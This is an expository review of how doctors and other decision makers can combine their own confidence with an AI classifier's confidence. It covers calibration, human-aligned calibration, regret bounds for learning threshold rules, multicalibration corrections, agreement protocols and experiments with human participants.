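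Elga also thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, because an opinion can be evidence about the person who holds it. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Similarly, a classifier's high confidence can be evidence that it has misread its input. Suppose that it reads 9,900 of 10,000 scans properly. Among these, it states b = 0.6 for 100 patients, 60 of whom are ill, and b = 0.99 for 10 patients, all of whom are ill. The other 100 files are corrupted, and it states b = 0.99 for every one of them, though only one of these patients is ill. Then 60% of patients at b = 0.6 are ill, but only 11 of 110, or 10%, at b = 0.99. A user who can't see which files are corrupted should therefore trust a b of 0.99 less than a b of 0.6.

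Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with her opinions than with your own, as though you had given her power of attorney. Their theory also covers experts who aren't certain that they deserve deference. Exact agreement with such an expert is impossible: once you suppose that her opinions are the expert's, you are certain of something that she doubts. Dorst and colleagues therefore replace "exactly x" with "at least t". For a single yes-or-no question, their condition amounts to

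P(Y = 1 | b ≥ t) ≥ t and P(Y = 1 | b ≤ t) ≤ t, for every t.

They call this Simple Trust. Total Trust extends it from probabilities to estimates of any quantity. They prove that when you defer to an expert on every question, Total Trust is equivalent to preferring to hand over decisions to that expert. For an expert on only one subject, they leave part of the equivalence as a conjecture. *Local Trust* defends this limited version as the right account of handing over decisions, for example to a weather service you trust about umbrellas but not share prices.

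With two outcomes and two decisions, the proof is short. Suppose a user lets the model decide, and it treats a patient whenever b ≥ c. Compared with treating no one, this gains (g0 + g1)·(P(Y = 1 | b ≥ c) − c) for each treated patient. Compared with treating everyone, it gains (g0 + g1)·(c − P(Y = 1 | b < c)) for each untreated patient. Under Simple Trust, neither gain can be negative.

Simple Trust doesn't make a monotone policy best, even when b is the only evidence. Here is a model with 100 patients at each of four levels:

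| Model confidence b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Of the 200 patients with b of at least 0.6, 65% are ill, compared with 35% of the 200 with b of at most 0.4. The condition holds at the other levels too. With c = 0.5, an office that lets the model decide is right for 260 of the 400 patients, compared with 200 if it treats everyone or no one. But the best monotone policy is right for 300, and the best policy overall, which treats only patients with b of 0.4 or 0.9, is right for 340. Deference in this sense means only that using the model's opinions is better than ignoring them. A user who knew the table should still trust the model less at 0.6 than at 0.4.

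A doctor who trusts both her own confidence and the model's faces another constraint. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that you can't treat each of two forecasters as an expert and also adopt a weighted average of their forecasts whenever they differ, unless you are sure that they will agree. Schwarz's argument covers many other ways of combining forecasts. Suppose that neither forecaster ever gives a chance of rain below 1%. Because you treat the first as an expert, your own probability has to average 1% over the days when the first forecasts 1%. If you believe 1% when both forecast 1%, and something higher whenever the second forecasts more, your average will be above 1%.

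So a doctor who regards both h and b as calibrated shouldn't average them, but she may still follow a monotone rule. For example, if the two confidences are independent given the outcome, the correct probability rises with both.

### Why a general rule is hard to learn

None of these accounts of rationality requires a monotone rule. But they mostly describe someone who already has opinions about how much to trust the model, and a doctor with a new system has to form them from experience. With four levels of h and 100 of b, there are 2^400 (about 10^120) possible policies. About 104 million are monotone in b at each level of h, and only about 4.6 million are monotone in both confidences.

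Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure this difficulty by regret, the utility lost while learning. If regret over T decisions grows like √T, the average loss per decision shrinks like 1/√T, so the learner's decisions eventually become almost as good as the best ones. They assume full feedback, meaning the learner sees the outcome whatever she decides, just as a trader can see the prices of stocks she didn't buy.

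Without alignment, their lower limit on regret is on the order of √(|H|·|B|·T), for |H| levels of h and |B| levels of b. The proof uses populations in which one decision is slightly better than the other at each pair (h, b), and the learner can infer nothing about one pair from the others. If the advantage is ε, the learner needs roughly 1/ε² patients at a pair to detect it. Each pair gets about T/(|H|·|B|) patients, so an advantage of about √(|H|·|B|/T) goes undetected. Losing that much on a fixed share of the T decisions gives a total regret on the order of √(|H|·|B|·T).

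For example, 10,000 patients spread over 400 pairs give 25 patients per pair. If treatment benefits 55% of all patients at a pair, there is about a 31% chance that it benefits fewer than half of the 25. The doctor would then conclude that she shouldn't treat such patients.

### Learning thresholds instead

Under perfect alignment, the algorithm of Corvelo Benz and colleagues has to learn only one threshold on b for each level of h. It chooses treatment for a new patient if b is above the threshold that would have given the highest utility on past patients with the same h.

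Suppose the record for high h contains six patients, and the utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one:

| Model confidence b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the patient benefit? | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Correct decisions with this b as the threshold | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The algorithm picks 0.3. If the next patient has high h and b = 0.6, it treats her, although the only past patient with that b didn't benefit. A learner who kept a separate record for each pair would leave her untreated. Under perfect alignment, the algorithm is right to discount the one bad result at 0.6, because patients at 0.6 can't do worse on average than those at 0.4 and 0.5. If there were a real dip at 0.6, the algorithm would keep treating these patients by mistake.

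The table also suggests why the number of levels of b stops mattering. A learner who treats every pair separately learns about only one pair from each patient, but here each patient counts for or against every threshold. For example, the patient at 0.8 who benefited counts in favor of all the thresholds below 0.8. All thresholds between two neighboring values of b in the record would have led to the same decisions for the past patients, so the algorithm never has to compare more than n + 1 thresholds for n past patients, even if b is continuous.

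The proof makes this precise with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. Take n observations of some quantity, and for each value z compare the observed share at or below z with the true share. The inequality states that the chance of a gap larger than ε anywhere on the scale is at most

2·e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 observations, the whole observed curve is within about 0.043 of the true one with a probability of 95%, whether the scale has ten values or infinitely many. A threshold's expected utility depends on only three such shares: the patients with b at or below the threshold, those among them who wouldn't benefit, and the patients above it who wouldn't benefit. The algorithm can therefore estimate all thresholds accurately at once. The error for a given h shrinks with the number of past patients at that h, and adding up the losses gives the upper limit on regret stated earlier:

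√(|H|·T·log T).

How much this helps depends on how finely the model reports its confidence. With four levels of h and 10,000 decisions, and ignoring constant factors, the two expressions are 2,000 and about 607 if b has 100 levels, and about 632 and 607 if b has ten. Alignment therefore does little to speed up learning for a doctor whose software displays only a few levels of confidence.

With utilities between 0 and 1 and four levels of h, the constants in the proof make its bound on the algorithm's regret larger than T, the number of decisions, until T reaches about 8,800. Until then, the bound doesn't rule out that every decision is as bad as possible. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

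Corvelo Benz and colleagues also give a bound of √(T·log T), without |H|, for cases where b takes countably many values and √|H| is at most a constant times log T. Their proof treats the thresholds for all levels of h as one object and extends the inequality to cover it, but the last step still contains the fourth root of |H|. The stated bound is right when the number of levels of h is fixed, but the earlier bound then has the same order. If |H| grows as fast as the condition allows, the proof gives only √T·log T. The second proof improves the dependence on |H| from its square root to its fourth root.

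### Tests on recorded decisions

In their tests on the card game and the Human-AI Interactions dataset, Corvelo Benz and colleagues scored a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and ran each learner through the recorded cases 100 times in random order. They tested their own algorithm, a baseline that learned every pair separately, and two older algorithms. Follow-the-leader keeps a running total for each threshold. Online isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve to the outcomes at each h and treats when the curve is above c.

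Except on the census task, the three learners that assume a rising probability found the best policy and had lower regret than the baseline. They did about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from the assumption, whatever the algorithm. The table shows the tasks from the Human-AI Interactions dataset, with ten levels of b:

| Task | Cases | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Lower regret than the baseline? |
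|---|---|---|---|---|
| City in a photo | 4,543 | 0.0003 | 0.065 | yes |
| Period of a painting | 4,701 | 0.0009 | 0.108 | yes |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 2,878 | 0.0010 | 0.130 | yes |
| Income from census data | 2,941 | 0.0298 | 0.673 | no |

On the census task, the share of people with high incomes didn't rise steadily with b at a given h, so no set of thresholds matches the best policy. The regret of a learner restricted to thresholds therefore grows in proportion to T. The baseline improves more slowly at first but can eventually learn where the share falls as b rises.

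When alignment fails, the algorithm still finds the best threshold for each h, and the 2023 theorem on approximate alignment limits how much worse these thresholds can be than the best policy. With the utilities in these tests, the limit is five times the maximum alignment error. This is about 3.4 per decision for the census task, which is uninformative because a wrong decision lowers utility by only 2. The limit for the city task is 0.33, equivalent to about 16 percentage points of accuracy.

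The census result may overstate the benefit of learning each pair separately. Many participants answered the same few questions, so the baseline could learn that a particular question was odd and do better when it came up again. A doctor wouldn't get this advantage, because each patient is new.

The successes are limited evidence too. The three learners need only the weaker property that the probability rises with b at each h, so the tests don't show that full alignment is useful. They also don't show that alignment helps every learner, because a learner that treats each pair separately doesn't use the order among the pairs.

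### How far the argument from learning goes

For a doctor with few past cases, a monotone rule can be the better choice even if she suspects that the best policy isn't monotone. Suppose that the best thresholds lose δ per decision compared with the best policy. After T decisions this adds up to δT, while learning every pair separately costs something like √(|H|·|B|·T). Leaving out constants, the two are equal when

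T = |H|·|B| / δ².

That is 4,000 decisions with 40 pairs and δ = 0.1, and 100,000 with δ = 0.02. Until then, the simpler rule does better despite its built-in error. So learning about a reversal may be worthwhile if it is large and common, but not if it is small.

This comparison assumes that the doctor sees the outcome after either decision, but often she learns whether a treatment works only if she gives it. If she treats patients only when b is above 0.6, she may notice that her threshold is too low, because the patients just above it do badly. To find out that it is too high, she would have to treat some patients below it, against her current judgment. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that their lower limit on regret extends easily to this setting.

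The analysis also assumes that the model and its degree of alignment stay the same. A doctor who sees 20 relevant patients a week would need more than eight years to reach the 8,800 decisions at which the proven limit becomes informative. If the developer updates the model in the meantime, thresholds based on her old records may be wrong. Her own confidence may also change as she gains experience or gets used to the model.

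Corvelo Benz and colleagues present the algorithm only as a way to study how hard the problem is, and it isn't a model of how people learn. Unlike the algorithm, people may remember striking cases better than ordinary ones, or stick with the first threshold that seems to work. A problem that is easier for the algorithm is probably easier for people too, but these tests don't establish that.

The argument from learning also has a gap, because it favors simple rules in general, and monotone rules are only one kind. The number of levels of b drops out because a threshold rule has only one switch for each h, whichever direction it goes. A rule that treats when b is below a threshold is therefore just as easy to learn. A rule that treats when b is between two values is nearly as easy. The share of patients in an interval is the difference between two points on the cumulative curve, so its error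 is at most twice as large. To choose a rising rule in advance, the doctor needs some reason to think that higher confidence is better news.

A Bayesian can have such a reason without committing to a monotone rule. Suppose that 70% of patients at one value of b benefit, and that she is 95% sure that 70% also benefit at a slightly higher value, with a 5% chance that only 30% do. If c = 0.5, she starts by treating patients at the higher value. If 4 of the first 10 benefit, the chance of a reversal rises to 22%, but she still expects 61% to benefit, so she keeps treating them. If only 3 of the 10 benefit, the chance of a reversal rises to 61% and she expects only 46% to benefit, so she should stop treating at the higher value while continuing at the lower one.

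## How can a model's confidence be adjusted to have the property?

If a model isn't aligned with its users, its developer can change the confidence it displays. The best-studied method recalibrates the model separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, so the number she sees depends on her confidence as well as on the patient's data. This makes the model both aligned and calibrated. But the method needs a lot of data, and if it works perfectly, the doctor's confidence adds no information to the model's.

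### Calibration within each level of human confidence

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a safeguard against discrimination. A bank's model can give every member of a disadvantaged group the same low probability of repaying a loan and still be calibrated for the group as a whole. This hurts the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap.

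In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez apply this to the groups formed by the levels of human confidence. If h has four levels, there are four groups, and the model must be calibrated in each:

P(Y = 1 | h, b) = b, for every h and b that occur together.

Ordinary calibration requires this only on average over h. Their Theorem 8 states that a model that is multicalibrated on these groups within a tolerance of α/2 has human-aligned calibration within α. To see why, take two pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′. Apart from the small share of patients that the tolerance allows one to set aside,

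P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ b + α/2 and P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) ≥ b′ − α/2.

The first probability therefore exceeds the second by at most b − b′ + α, which is at most α because b ≤ b′. The proof does not use the order of h and h′, so once the model is multicalibrated, ordering patients by b alone is correct to within α, even if the doctor's own confidence is unreliable.

Alignment doesn't require multicalibration. The model in the earlier table of 360 patients was perfectly aligned, although its probabilities were correct only when averaged over h.

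### Repairing the example with six pairs

In the example with six pairs of confidences, a calibrated model left every monotone policy at least 6.7 percentage points short of the best one. The correction replaces b at each pair with the share of patients there who would benefit:

| Corrected confidence | Original b = 0.433 | Original b = 0.5 | Original b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High h | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
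| Middle h | 0.3 | 0.7 | none |
| Low h | 0.3 | none | none |

The doctor now sees only two values, each for 300 patients. If she treats at 0.7 and not at 0.3, she is right for 420 of the 600 patients, which is the full 70%. Her policy is a threshold at 0.5, so it is monotone.

The improvement comes from giving the model a new input, the decision maker's own confidence h. The model can now assign different confidence values to two patients with identical records if the doctor's confidence differs between them. Most current systems don't use h, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present the dependence on it as a challenge to standard practice.

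### Iterative correction on a fixed grid

In reality the developer doesn't know the share at each pair and has to estimate it from past patients whose h, b and outcome are on record. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed an iterative method. For levels of human confidence it works like this:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into cells of width λ, and sort the patients at each level of h into these cells by b.
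2. Find a cell, at some level of h, where the average b differs from the share with Y = 1 by more than a tolerance α′. Ignore cells with very few patients.
3. Add the difference to every b in that cell. If the average is 0.43 and the share is 0.70, each b there rises by 0.27.
4. Repeat until no such cell remains. One pass may not be enough, because the changed values move into other cells and alter the averages there.
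5. Replace each b with the average of all the values in its cell.

The result is multicalibrated within α′ + λ. To get aligned calibration within α = 0.2 from Theorem 8, the developer would set both α′ and λ to 0.05. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove that the result is aligned within 2α′ + λ, so α′ can rise to 0.075 if only alignment matters.

A coarse grid can make the doctor's decisions worse. In the example with six pairs, suppose the cells are 0.2 wide and α′ is 0.1. The original values 0.433 and 0.5 fall into the same cell. At high h, the average in that cell is 0.467 and the share who benefit is 0.5, so the method changes nothing. It also changes nothing at middle h. The last step then merges the two values. The doctor sees 0.467 for 400 patients, half of whom would benefit, and at best is right for 56.7% of all patients. Before the correction, a monotone policy could be right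 for 63.3%. With cells 0.05 wide, the method produces the table above.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration hardly reduces a model's accuracy, and that large changes to its predictions make them more accurate. They measure accuracy by the squared error of the model's own number, so their guarantee doesn't cover what a user can achieve by combining b with h. With the coarse grid, the average squared distance between b and the true shares falls from 0.031 to 0.027, even though the doctor's best possible result gets worse.

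The iterative method also needs a lot of data. Each step depends on what earlier steps found in the same records, so the method can fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one record can influence the result. The number of records they need grows like 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

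### Equal-sized bins for each level of h

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed their method for groups that may overlap. The levels of human confidence don't overlap, which permits something simpler. Uniform-mass binning is a way of calibrating a model that dates from 2001, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez run it once for each level:

1. Take the past patients at one level of h and sort them by b.
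2. Cut the list into N bins with equal numbers of patients.
3. Calculate the share with Y = 1 in each bin.
4. For a new patient, ask the doctor for h, find the bin that contains the model's b, and display that bin's share.

Using the same patients to set the edges of the bins and to calculate the shares within them does not bias the estimates, as Gupta and Ramdas (2021) prove in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*. Once the edges are fixed, the patients between two edges behave like a fresh random sample from that range.

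Their result gives the number of past patients needed at each level of h. For |H| levels, N bins and a probability ξ of failure, aligned calibration within α requires

N·(2·ln(2·|H|·N/ξ)/α² + 2)

patients per level. With four levels, five bins, α = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, this is about 6,000 per level, or 1,200 per bin. Most of it comes from α, because the error of an estimated share shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. Halving α therefore quadruples the requirement, and doubling the number of bins slightly more than doubles it.

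Theorem 9 of the 2023 paper turns this into a size for the whole calibration set. If the rarest level of h makes up a share γ of all patients, the set must be of the order of

|H|·N/(α²·γ) × log(|H|·N/ξ).

With the constants from the proof and four equally common levels, this comes to about 640,000 patients. The proof leaves a very wide margin to ensure that every level gets enough patients, and a direct calculation shows that about 28,000 would be enough. A rare level is a more serious problem, since collecting 6,000 patients at a level that occurs in 5% of cases requires 120,000 patients in total.

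In practice, fewer cases may be enough. On records of credit card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas reached a slightly weaker guarantee with 500 cases, although their theory required 1,500. They suggest five bins for 1,000 cases, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. Using too few bins loses information, as a coarse grid does. With two bins per level in the six-pair example, the doctor would see 0.567 for every patient at high h and could be right for only 63.3% of all patients.

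Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the correction on the version of their card game in which biased samples had made alignment worst. They used data from 260 additional players, after excluding 42, with four levels of h and five bins per level. The AI's confidence had only 12 values, so they added a little random noise to break ties. For new players, the maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12 and the expected alignment error fell from 0.0069 to 0.0024. The players' guesses also improved slightly.

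So the correction was far from perfect. With about 6,200 games spread evenly over the 20 bins, the formula guarantees alignment only within about 0.20, which is no better than the uncorrected AI. The researchers also had an advantage that a clinic lacks, because they knew the true share of red cards in each pile. Using that share instead of the color of the card drawn made their estimates more precise.

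### What is left for the doctor's own confidence

After a perfect correction, P(Y = 1 | h, b) equals b, so the best policy is to treat when b is at least c, whatever h is. The doctor is then in the same position as the screening office that sees only b. Because b already reflects her view, she doesn't need a rule for combining h with b. One could fairly object that this avoids the original problem instead of solving it.

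Real corrections are only approximate, so h may still contain some information, but this gives the doctor little reason to use h. What remains is mostly estimation error, and she doesn't know its direction. If the errors are at most 0.05, h can matter only for patients whose b is within 0.05 of her threshold.

A better reply is that h is a crude summary of what she knows. Suppose 100 patients have high h and a corrected b of 0.6. She noticed a symptom in 50 of them, and 40 of those would benefit from treatment. Only 20 of the other 50 would. She called them all "high", so the correction gave them all the same b. If c is 0.7, she should treat the patients with the symptom even though b is below c. But alignment doesn't guarantee anything about these finer judgments, which can contain new reversals. She could report h in more levels, but each extra level needs its own data.

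The correction also leaves the decision threshold, c, to the decision maker. A patient who dreads a drug's side effects has a higher c than one who doesn't, and b doesn't reflect that difference. The decision maker may also be legally responsible for the decision. The system still needs her judgment, because h is one of its inputs.

Because the corrected b already accounts for h, a doctor who trusts the correction doesn't have to learn a separate threshold on b for each level of h. But she has to know that b includes her own view. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she counts her evidence twice. For example, with a base rate of 0.5, h = 0.7 and a corrected b of 0.7, multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.84, when the right answer is 0.7.

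### Recording the doctor's confidence

The correction works only if the doctor states h before she sees b, both while the developer collects data and for every patient afterward. A clinic's software would have to withhold the model's number until she states h, as in the card game.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that the correction also gets worse if the doctor reports h carelessly. In the example with six pairs, if she confuses high and middle h for a random 20% of the patients at b = 0.5, the corrected values become 0.38 and 0.62 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. These values are correct for the levels she reports, but she is now right for 62% of these patients instead of 70%.

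A doctor who has already made up her mind could report whichever level of h produces the number she wants. For a patient with an original b of 0.433, reporting high h instead of middle h changes the displayed number from 0.3 to 0.7.

Few doctors could supply enough data on their own. At 20 relevant patients a week, one doctor would need about 23 years to collect 6,000 at each of four levels. A developer therefore has to pool records from many doctors, as was done with players in the card game. The correction then fits the average doctor, but one doctor may say "high" where another would say "very high".

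The real chance that corresponds to a given h can also change once people work with the model. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancerous cells. They practiced with feedback, then with an AI's predictions shown after each judgment, and finally worked alone. In the group whose AI gave cautious probabilities, almost half of people's judgments were at most 10% or at least 90% at the start, but fewer than 40% were at the end. By the study's average fitted curve, a report of 90% corresponded to a real chance of roughly 68% before and 77% after. A correction based on the earlier reports would therefore give a probability about 9 points too low for a later report of 90%.

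Reports hardly changed in the groups that saw only the AI's labels or a more confident version of its probabilities, so the drift seems to depend on what the model displays. Developers can respond by periodically collecting new data. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that methods for updating multicalibration continuously may help, but leave this to future work.

### Correcting only the order

Alignment only requires the probabilities to be in the right order, while multicalibration also requires their values to be right. In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez guessed that algorithms designed to achieve alignment directly would need less data and computation than multicalibration does. Three years later, Corvelo Benz and colleagues still recommended multicalibration for achieving alignment.

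The guess is plausible when the probabilities are far apart. With 25 patients at each of two pairs whose true shares are 0.3 and 0.7, the observed shares will be in the wrong order well under 1% of the time. Estimating one of those shares to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 patients. When the shares are close together, their order is also hard to find, but getting it wrong does less damage.

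But alignment alone can be a poor target. In the example with six pairs, a developer could replace the original values 0.433 and 0.5 at high h with 0.467 and leave everything else unchanged. The model would then be perfectly aligned, but the doctor would be right for at most 63.3% of patients, the same as under the best monotone policy before the change. To reach 70%, the model has to give the two groups different values, in the reverse of their original order.

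### Exchanging predictions until they agree

The doctor and the model could also exchange probability estimates. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a procedure in which the model gives a probability, the doctor responds with hers, and the model revises its own, repeating until the two differ by at most ε. The paper shows how to convert any existing model into one that can take part.

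The model and the doctor must both satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. In each round, the speaker's predictions must be calibrated among the cases where the other side has just given a particular answer. For the model, this condition is much like multicalibration on the levels of h, with the doctor's latest answer in place of h.

If both do, the conversations are usually limited in length. Whenever one side replaces the other's prediction with its own, the average squared error falls by the average squared difference between the two predictions. So if they still differ by more than ε in more than a share δ of cases, each round lowers the error by at least δ·ε². The error can't start above 1, which leaves room for at most

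1/(ε²·δ)

rounds. Over a long enough series of cases, they therefore agree within that many rounds in all but a share δ of them, and their final predictions have a lower squared error than either side's first ones. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, far too many for a clinic, though real conversations may be much shorter. In another version, the two sides exchange only the decisions they recommend. The limit is then 1/(ε·δ), or 100 rounds, and they agree when each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own.

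The condition on the doctor is weaker than full rationality, since a Bayesian with correct prior beliefs would always meet it. A doctor could also meet it by repeating the model's confidence, but then the conversation would end at once and nobody would gain. Meeting it in a useful conversation is harder. In the example with six pairs, a doctor with high h would have to answer 0.3 when the model's confidence is 0.5, and 0.7 when it is 0.433, so she would need to know the pattern that the correction learns from data.

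A doctor's and a model's predictions can agree without combining all their information. Suppose a patient benefits exactly when two tests give the same result, and each test is independently equally likely to be positive or negative. The doctor has one result and the model has the other. Both predict a 0.5 probability of benefit, so they agree immediately, although the two results together would show whether the patient benefits.

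### Building a new forecaster from several

In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) combine several calibrated forecasters into a new one without using outcome data. They assume that there are finitely many types of patient, and that the developer knows how common each type is and what each forecaster reports for it. The developer doesn't know the true probability for each type, but can sometimes deduce it because the forecasters are calibrated.

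In their example, three types are equally common. One forecaster reports 0.3 for types 1 and 2 and 0.7 for type 3. Another reports 0.1 for type 1 and 0.6 for types 2 and 3. Type 1 must therefore have a probability of 0.1 and type 3 a probability of 0.7. Types 1 and 2 average 0.3, so type 2 must have a probability of 0.5. A new forecaster can then report all three probabilities.

Tang and Zhang guarantee that the new forecaster is calibrated and at least as useful as a chosen original one for every decision problem. It also cannot be improved further with the same information. They give an efficient algorithm for finding this forecaster if it may choose at random between reports for the same type of patient. If it must report the same number for the same type, the problem is NP-hard even with only two forecasters, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

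The method can't repair the example with six pairs. Suppose the doctor's three levels are calibrated probabilities and the six pairs are the types. Calibration then determines that the share is 0.3 at low h and 0.7 at b = 0.7. For the other four pairs, calibration is consistent with both the true pattern, in which patients at high h do worse at b = 0.5 than at b = 0.433, and the reverse, in which they do better. The new forecaster can only report 0.5 for all four, so the doctor is right for 56.7% of patients, the same as with h or b alone. To find out which pattern is real, someone has to record h, b and the outcome for the same patients.

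## What have studies with people found?

In several experiments, researchers recorded people's own confidence, a model's confidence and the outcome for the same cases. On average, people trust a model more as its stated confidence rises. It is less clear that alignment helps them make better decisions. The one experiment designed to test this found a large benefit, but most of it probably came from other differences between the groups.

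### Do people follow a monotone rule?

For their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used 15,063 predictions from the Human-AI Interactions dataset, made by 471 people in the United States who believed that the advice they saw was 80% accurate. Each participant judged a case and stated their confidence, then saw the advice and stated their confidence again. Some participants believed that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person, but both groups saw the same numbers. The advice, b, was actually a noisy average of about 50 other people's judgments, so its errors may resemble the participants' own errors more than a real classifier's would.

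For each task and each combination of h and b, the researchers calculated the average change in people's confidence that Y = 1 after they saw the advice. In all four tasks, this change rose with b, whatever people had thought at first, even in the census task, where the share of cases with Y = 1 often fell as b rose.

These changes don't show whether final confidence also rises with h. People who start with a low h have more room to move up, and could in principle end above people who started higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that in every group in the card game, the probability that a player's final guess was red, averaged over players, rose with both the player's initial confidence and the AI's. The data can't show whether this was true of each player, because each played 24 rounds and there were 48 combinations of four levels of h and twelve of b.

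In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, seeing a model's confidence made people trust the model more as that confidence rose. To check whether people agree with a model more at high confidence just because those cases are easier, the experiment showed the confidence to only half of its 72 participants. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. They saw eight cases from each of five bands of model confidence. Participants who could see the confidence switched to the model's prediction more often as it rose, mainly when it was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often in every band. The same pattern appeared when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing what the model predicted. Each of the experiment's eight conditions had only nine people.

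People also respond to stated confidence when it has little value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A scripted "AI" then suggested an answer, which was right for half of the puzzles, and described its confidence as high, medium or low. Its confidence was high or low on 15 puzzles, and on eight of those it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Participants were still more likely to accept advice given with high confidence, even when the advice was wrong. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. They may have trusted the labels partly because the first three puzzles included no wrong advice or misleading labels.

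These experiments support the assumption that people start out monotone, but they don't show that people would stay monotone after long experience with a model for which another strategy worked better. The least aligned group in the card game came closest to testing this, since its players saw the drawn card after every round and could in principle have learned about the reversals. But a player who correctly guesses red for a pile with 60% red cards still loses 40% of the time, and 24 rounds of such noisy feedback are far too few to learn about the reversals.

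### Comparing tasks with different degrees of alignment

If misalignment harms monotone decision makers, people should get more from a model in tasks where it is better aligned with them. The 2023 paper looked for this pattern in the four tasks. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), this time for how well confidence separates cases with Y = 1 from cases with Y = 0. The table lists the tasks from the most to the least aligned:

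| Task | Expected alignment error | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| City in a photo | 0.00006 | 84.4% | above 84.4% |
| Period of a painting | 0.00045 | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 0.0038 | 89.9% | below 89.9% |
| Income from census data | 0.0090 | 80.0% | 79.9% |

In all four tasks, people did better with the AI than without it. Their AUC rose from 72.7% to 82.0% for paintings, for example, and from 77.3% to 79.9% for census data. But they outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, which was also the most aligned. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez see this as support for both of their main theorems, that monotone policies can fail under calibration and that they are near-optimal under alignment.

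The support is weak, because it comes from comparing people with the AI alone, not with the best policy. A monotone decision maker can always match the AI, however misaligned it is, by ignoring her own view and following b, which is a monotone policy. Misalignment can stop her from getting the full benefit of combining h and b, but it can't explain why people did worse than b alone on three tasks. More likely, they gave their own judgment too much weight.

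The sizes of the shortfalls don't fit the theory well either. On the census task, which was by far the least aligned, people with the AI came within 0.1 points of the AI alone. On the painting task, where the expected alignment error was a twentieth as large, they fell 4.7 points short of it. So only the city task clearly fits the theory, and it differs from the other tasks in much more than alignment.

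Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that the comparison is between tasks, uses other researchers' data, and doesn't show that better alignment would improve decisions in any one task. They called for an experiment to test that, and ran one themselves.

### Varying alignment in a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez published the results in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. They recruited 703 people, and 302 of them supplied data for the multicalibration procedure. They split the other 401 among four groups, then excluded those who gave unusual answers to the attention checks, which left 340. Players earned £0.12 per point.

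Three groups had the same AI. One saw a fair sample of cards, one saw a sample biased away from the AI's confidence, and one saw a sample biased toward the AI's confidence, often overshooting it. A fourth group also saw cards biased toward the AI's confidence, but its AI had been corrected by multicalibration.

The best guess for a pile is the color of most of its cards. For each group, the researchers estimated how often players' final guesses matched the best guess, separately for rounds in which the first guess had been right or wrong by this standard. The last column compares each group with the least aligned one:

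| Cards the player saw | Players | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Advantage after a wrong first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 79 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | at least 0.15 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 85 | 0.00065 | 0.10 | at least 0.15 |
| Biased toward the AI's confidence | 85 | 0.00693 | 0.20 | – |
| Biased toward it, with a corrected AI | 91 | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

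An advantage of 0.15 means that for every 100 wrong first guesses, players in the better-aligned group ended with the best guess in 15 more cases. The evidence ratio, which is the probability that there is an advantage divided by the probability that there isn't, was above 100 for both groups. Results were less favorable when the first guess was right, because the AI misled some players in both groups.

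For the corrected AI, the estimated advantage was 0.02 whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence ratio was above 100 after right first guesses but only 2.59 after wrong ones, which corresponds to a probability of about 72% that there was any advantage.

The large advantage is hard to attribute to alignment because players in the first three groups had the same AI but saw different evidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez separated right from wrong first guesses because misleading cards were more common in some groups. But the wrong first guesses still aren't comparable across groups, because they came from different piles.

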